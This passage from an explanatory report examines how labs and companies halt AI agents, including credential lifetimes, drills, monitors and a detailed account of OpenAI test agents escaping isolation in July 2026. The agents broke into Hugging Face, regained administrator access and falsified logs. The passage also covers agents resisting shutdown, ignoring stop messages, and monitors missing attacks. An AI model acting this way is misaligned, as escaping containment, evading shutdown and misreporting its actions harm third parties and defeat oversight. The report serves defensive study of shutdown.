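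A company that stops its own agent can make a similar mistake. Large jobs often have a lead agent that hands out tasks to others. *The 35% Problem*, a blog post by the technology company SoftwareSeni, describes shutdown procedures that stop only the lead agent and leave the others running with the credentials they received at the start. Halting the model would at least interrupt all the agents that depend on it.

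The number of live credentials after a halt depends on how quickly the company issues them and how long they last:

live credentials = credentials issued per hour × lifetime in hours.

If a company's agents receive 200 credentials an hour and each lasts 12 hours, about 2,400 are valid at any moment. If nobody revokes them after a halt, 1,200 will still be valid six hours later. If each lasted 15 minutes instead, only 50 would be valid at the time of the halt, and all of them would expire within 15 minutes. An outsider can check the lifetime in a configuration file without halting anything.

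Neither the lab nor the customer can stop both the model and the customer's agents alone. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, writes that a company running an agent on somebody else's model can revoke the agent's credentials and take it offline, but has no authority over the model. A lab that claims it can halt a model should therefore say whether it means only inference or also the agents it runs itself, such as a coding assistant on its own servers. It usually can't stop agents that customers run, only warn the customers quickly. Lieu's bill would require a company to notify users and operators after a shutdown order, which would at least prompt the factory to look for the steel-buying program.

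### How people stopped OpenAI's agents in July 2026

The best-documented attempt to stop a group of agents took place during OpenAI's tests of how well its models could hack. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No customer was using these agents, so stopping them wasn't the same as halting a deployed model, but the people involved faced many of the same problems.

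OpenAI had a chance to stop the tests two weeks earlier. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* records that a security alert on 27 June led staff to one of the hacking evaluations, and that the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal software service, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It rebuilt the service and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Within about a day, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board to coordinate.

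According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed agents leaving each other messages and getting online in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand how significant this was. OpenAI could have stopped the evaluations at any point, but no one there had both the information and a reason to stop them.

The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it two days later. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's own report by the IT company noze, puts the last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. Several security tools produced warnings during the attack, but nobody connected them in time.

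Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its own systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account that, while ending the intrusion, it also recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. From these logs it reconstructed about 17,600 actions. But it could not see who was running the agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company did not know whether they used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one, so it could not tell which lab to ask for a halt, or whether any lab could carry one out.

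OpenAI, by contrast, was running the models and had records of the agents' reasoning, but did not know the agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security tool flagged agents' activity inside OpenAI's own research systems, which had played no part in the attack. Investigators following up that alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its own investigation.

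Perez says attribution took four days, which fits the gap between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery. Attribution took a week from the end of the intrusion and nine days from the first theft of secrets. These longer figures matter more for a halt because agents were still active in OpenAI's systems until 19 July. Hugging Face had protected itself, but it couldn't stop agents on servers that it didn't control and whose owner it couldn't identify.

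Shutting everything down took longer still, as the table shows.

| Date | What people stopped | What continued or came back |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | OpenAI took the affected service offline and revoked the agents' credentials | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back online by the next day |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access | Agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July |
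| 19–20 July | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and removed accounts, programs and message stores that the agents had created | Other work using the same family of research models |
| 23 July | OpenAI had reports that all work using that family had stopped | A little-used checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the main research model and models derived from it | The same checkpoint |
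| 29 July | OpenAI found the checkpoint and shut it down | Nothing that OpenAI has reported |

The checkpoint was what this report calls a residual copy. OpenAI found it six days after staff had reported the shutdown complete, during one of the most serious incidents in the company's history and with outside security experts helping. A lab carrying out a routine halt would probably search less thoroughly.

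Outsiders would have had trouble noticing the error. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated the research model. The announcement may have been accurate, because the checkpoint found the next day could have been a different model in the same family. But a reader would reasonably have concluded that the shutdown was complete.

During the cleanup on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts and six groups of running programs that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Some access tokens that the agents had obtained were valid for a year. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model had found key material that earlier agents had left in storage, and used it to regain administrator access. Halting the first model would not have prevented this, because the second model's agents could use the key material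 already in storage.

OpenAI may be unable to remove some of what the agents left behind. In a letter to Sam Altman, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited new evidence that the agents had also taken over public websites to coordinate. Messages there could remain available to other agents until the sites' owners deleted them. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, has asked what happened to the credentials and data the models took, including what was kept and where it went. OpenAI answered an earlier list of questions from Casar and other members of Congress on 2 September but did not hand over the logs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

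*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the independent investigators METR and Redwood to examine only 7–13 July. Their investigation therefore could not verify any of the shutdowns after Hugging Face's. The public has only OpenAI's account of those later shutdowns, although that account is more believable because the company reported an embarrassing leftover copy.

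### OpenAI's new alarm system

OpenAI has since built a faster way to notice and stop dangerous agents during research. AI monitors read the agents' written reasoning and their actions, and alert staff. The most serious alerts, at any hour, page security and research staff who can end the experiment. The 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm, described earlier, applies to these alerts. OpenAI was also working on software that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the page, and on tools that would stop all evaluations of a certain type at once. In its September letter to Congress, it named "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as the eventual goal.

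On 11 July, the busiest day of the intrusion, Hugging Face counted 7,677 agent actions, or about 320 an hour. At that rate, agents could take 160 actions during the 30 minutes in which staff checked an alert, and another 160 if the alert itself took the full half hour that OpenAI allows. Control Room, the stopping system that OpenAI announced in November, needs up to 35 seconds, which is time for about three actions, so most of the delay comes from deciding whether to use it.

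Goryachev noted in September that OpenAI had published the time allowed for checking an alert, but not the total time from the first alert to a stopped agent. An outsider could measure that total by having a harmless program imitate a dangerous agent at a time the staff did not expect. The outsider would record when the monitor raised the alert, when somebody answered, when the activity was paused and when the last action left the system.

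Some staged alerts should be ambiguous, because the new rule about pausing applies when staff can't tell whether an alert is false. In June, staff traced an alert to a real evaluation and let the evaluation continue. A test in which the activity looks odd but has a plausible explanation would show whether the new rule leads them to pause instead. Once OpenAI has built the automatic ending, the outsider could test it by asking the person on call to ignore the page.

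Testing whether the monitors would notice a real problem is harder. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An outsider could check this by running the system on the July transcripts, but that would be a weak test of future performance. OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors for reviewing past activity. If it tuned the current system the same way, a good result on the July transcripts would be unsurprising. A test on kinds of transcripts the system's designers had never seen would be more informative.

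Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test in which Anthropic's monitors faced 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. They missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. Those figures come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and newer monitors may do better. But newer models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's written reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. A lab would therefore have to repeat the test for every new model.

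Autonomous shutdown would remove the half hour of checking, but it would make false alarms more disruptive. If a lab ran a million agent tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000, the system would shut down 100 harmless tasks every day. Staff would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. Outsiders should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate along with the time to stop, and test the monitor at the sensitivity the lab uses in deployment.

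### Products with no documented way to stop

People who buy agents often have less information than OpenAI's staff. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) compared the public documentation of 30 agent products. It found no documented way to stop agents in Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx or n8n's automations, although all of them can act autonomously. Some business platforms only let users stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

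A control may exist without an instruction for using it, and the companies may have added one since. But somebody who needs to stop an agent at night can't use a control they don't know about. A documented stop button may also do less than buyers expect. If it only ends the software's session with the model, the factory's scheduled job and steel-buying program would both keep running.

In the same month, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had trouble stopping OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Yue had told it to ask for confirmation before acting, but it began deleting large numbers of emails. Yue messaged it from a phone to stop, but it kept going until Yue ran to the computer and ended the program.

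The messages failed because they relied on the agent to read and obey them, whereas ending the program worked without the agent's cooperation. An outsider who watches a demonstration of a stop button should ask whether it sends the agent an instruction or ends the program. A button that sends an instruction could work in a hundred demonstrations and still fail when the agent has lost track of its instructions, which is when somebody is most likely to press it.

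Some companies sell controls that work from outside the agent. Axios describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that blocks the credentials an agent needs. It can stop a single request, session or agent, or everything in a company's account. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. A customer could test that claim with an agent designed to evade the block, but the control could only block credentials that MuleSoft's software manages, so an account the agent had opened for itself elsewhere might keep working.

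### Testing a halt in the middle of a task

A shutdown drill for an agent has to begin while the agent is partway through real work and continue until the tester has accounted for everything the agent started, whereas a drill for an ordinary model can end when the model stops answering.

For the purchasing agent, the tester would set up a fake supplier and a bank account with a small balance, then let the agent work for a few days to accumulate jobs, logins and open orders. The best time to halt it is after the supplier accepts an order but before the agent records it, because halting between tasks would be a much easier test to pass.

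The tester would then count three things:

- *Live credentials.* The tester tries every login, key and card the agent has had, and checks that each no longer works. The list should come from the systems that issued them, since an agent may have created accounts that its owner doesn't know about, as OpenAI's did.
- *Running processes.* The tester looks for programs, scheduled jobs and other agents that started because of the agent's work, on every machine it could reach.
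- *Outgoing actions.* The tester records orders, payments and messages where they arrive, such as at the fake supplier and the bank. The agent's own logs are less reliable, because some of OpenAI's agents had falsified theirs.

One count isn't enough, because a program that retries failed requests might act within a minute, while the Monday job won't run for six days. The tester should keep watching for at least as long as the longest schedule the agent could have set, or move the clock forward on a test system. The tester should also check which model the agent's software calls after the first error.

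A clean count could mean that nothing was left or that the tester missed something. To test the search, an inspector could secretly plant 20 harmless credentials and programs beforehand and see how many it finds. By the formula for clean runs, finding all 20 would put the 95% upper limit on the share of similar items missed at about 14%. That limit may not apply to items an agent hid deliberately, because the agent might choose a better hiding place than the inspector did.

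The tester also has to check what condition the halt left the work in. The EU AI Act does not define "safe state", so the tester and the factory would have to agree on a meaning in advance. For purchasing, it could mean that the factory has a record of every accepted order, that no payment has gone out without an order, and that a named person is responsible for anything unfinished. When the factory restores the agent, the agent should have a record of the first motor order so that it does not place the order again.

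A fast halt can make a safe state harder to reach. If the factory revokes every credential at once, nobody may be able to cancel the order for the motors. Perez uses the process plant as the example of a *sequenced shutdown*, in which the order of steps matters. The factory could block new purchases immediately, let a simple program with its own login cancel or complete open orders, and then revoke the remaining credentials. The cleanup program shouldn't use the halted model, or any other model that could repeat its mistakes.

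For a more dangerous agent, the factory might reasonably skip the cleanup and accept some confusion. The tester should therefore time the shutdown both with and without cleanup, because a lab or customer that has always practised with cleanup may hesitate to skip it.

### Agents that resist

Some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in tests, including the tests described in Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance*. A successful drill on a cooperative model is therefore weak evidence that the same procedure would work on an uncooperative one. The agent in the drill may have closed its own programs and reported its open orders, which is help its owner would not have if the agent resisted.

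To reduce the chance that a halt test succeeds only because the agent cooperates, testers can give the agent no warning and ignore everything it reports. They can also replace it with a program or another model instructed to keep working by any means available within a sealed test system. The stand-in might start a second copy of its program, save a login somewhere unexpected or leave instructions for another agent. If the halt still works, it does not depend on the agent's cooperation, at least against the tactics the stand-in tried. A more capable model might find others, so the result would hold only for agents about as resourceful as the stand-in.

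### One switch or several

Perez argues that the law should require a way to stop an agent at every point where someone could stop it. Many parties share control of an agent system, so stopping the activity at one point may leave it running at another. The July incident supports this argument, because Hugging Face could end the attack on its own servers without knowing where it came from, but only OpenAI could stop the models.

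How much evidence an outsider needs depends partly on whether any one of an agent's stop points can halt all of its activity or each controls only a part. Suppose there are three stop points, each of which works 90% of the time and fails independently. If any one of them can stop all the activity, the halt fails only 0.1% of the time (0.1^3). If each controls a different part, all three have to work, and the halt is incomplete about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9^3).

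The purchasing agent has both arrangements. The factory can prevent the steel-buying program from placing another order by either ending the program or revoking its login, but only the haulage firm can recall the truck. An outsider who counted the stop points without checking what each one controls could mistake the 27% case for the 0.1% case.

Critics doubt that kill switches deserve so much attention. In *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, Smith (2026) writes, "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't." NHI Mgmt Group's *AI agent kill switches expose a deeper NHI governance gap*, based on work by the security company Wing Security, takes a milder view. It treats a kill switch as a last resort and argues that shutdown means little unless each agent has its own identity and narrow permissions. *License to Kill*, by the market research firm ABI Research, concludes from the Hugging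 Face incident that revoking agents' access isn't enough without containment.

The incident partly supports these critics. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, and agents were back online within about a day of the evaluations resuming. But containment had also failed, since the agents were supposed to be isolated when they got out. ABI Research also blames a lack of internal monitoring, whereas OpenAI's report describes alerts on 27 June and 5 July that staff investigated. The evaluations continued after the first alert because people decided not to stop them, and better containment or a better switch would not have changed that decision.

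Cutting off network access ended the intrusion at Hugging Face, so a stop can sometimes contain such an incident. But by then the agents had already taken credentials and source code, which a stop can't bring back. Perez also expects some stops to fail and proposes separate safeguards for those cases. The two sides therefore disagree more about which part to rely on than about what to build.

Narrow permissions are also easier for an outsider to verify than a halt. If the factory's agent can spend at most $5,000 a day and its login expires after three days, anything still running after a failed halt can spend no more than $15,000 through that login. An inspector can confirm both limits in an afternoon by trying to exceed them.
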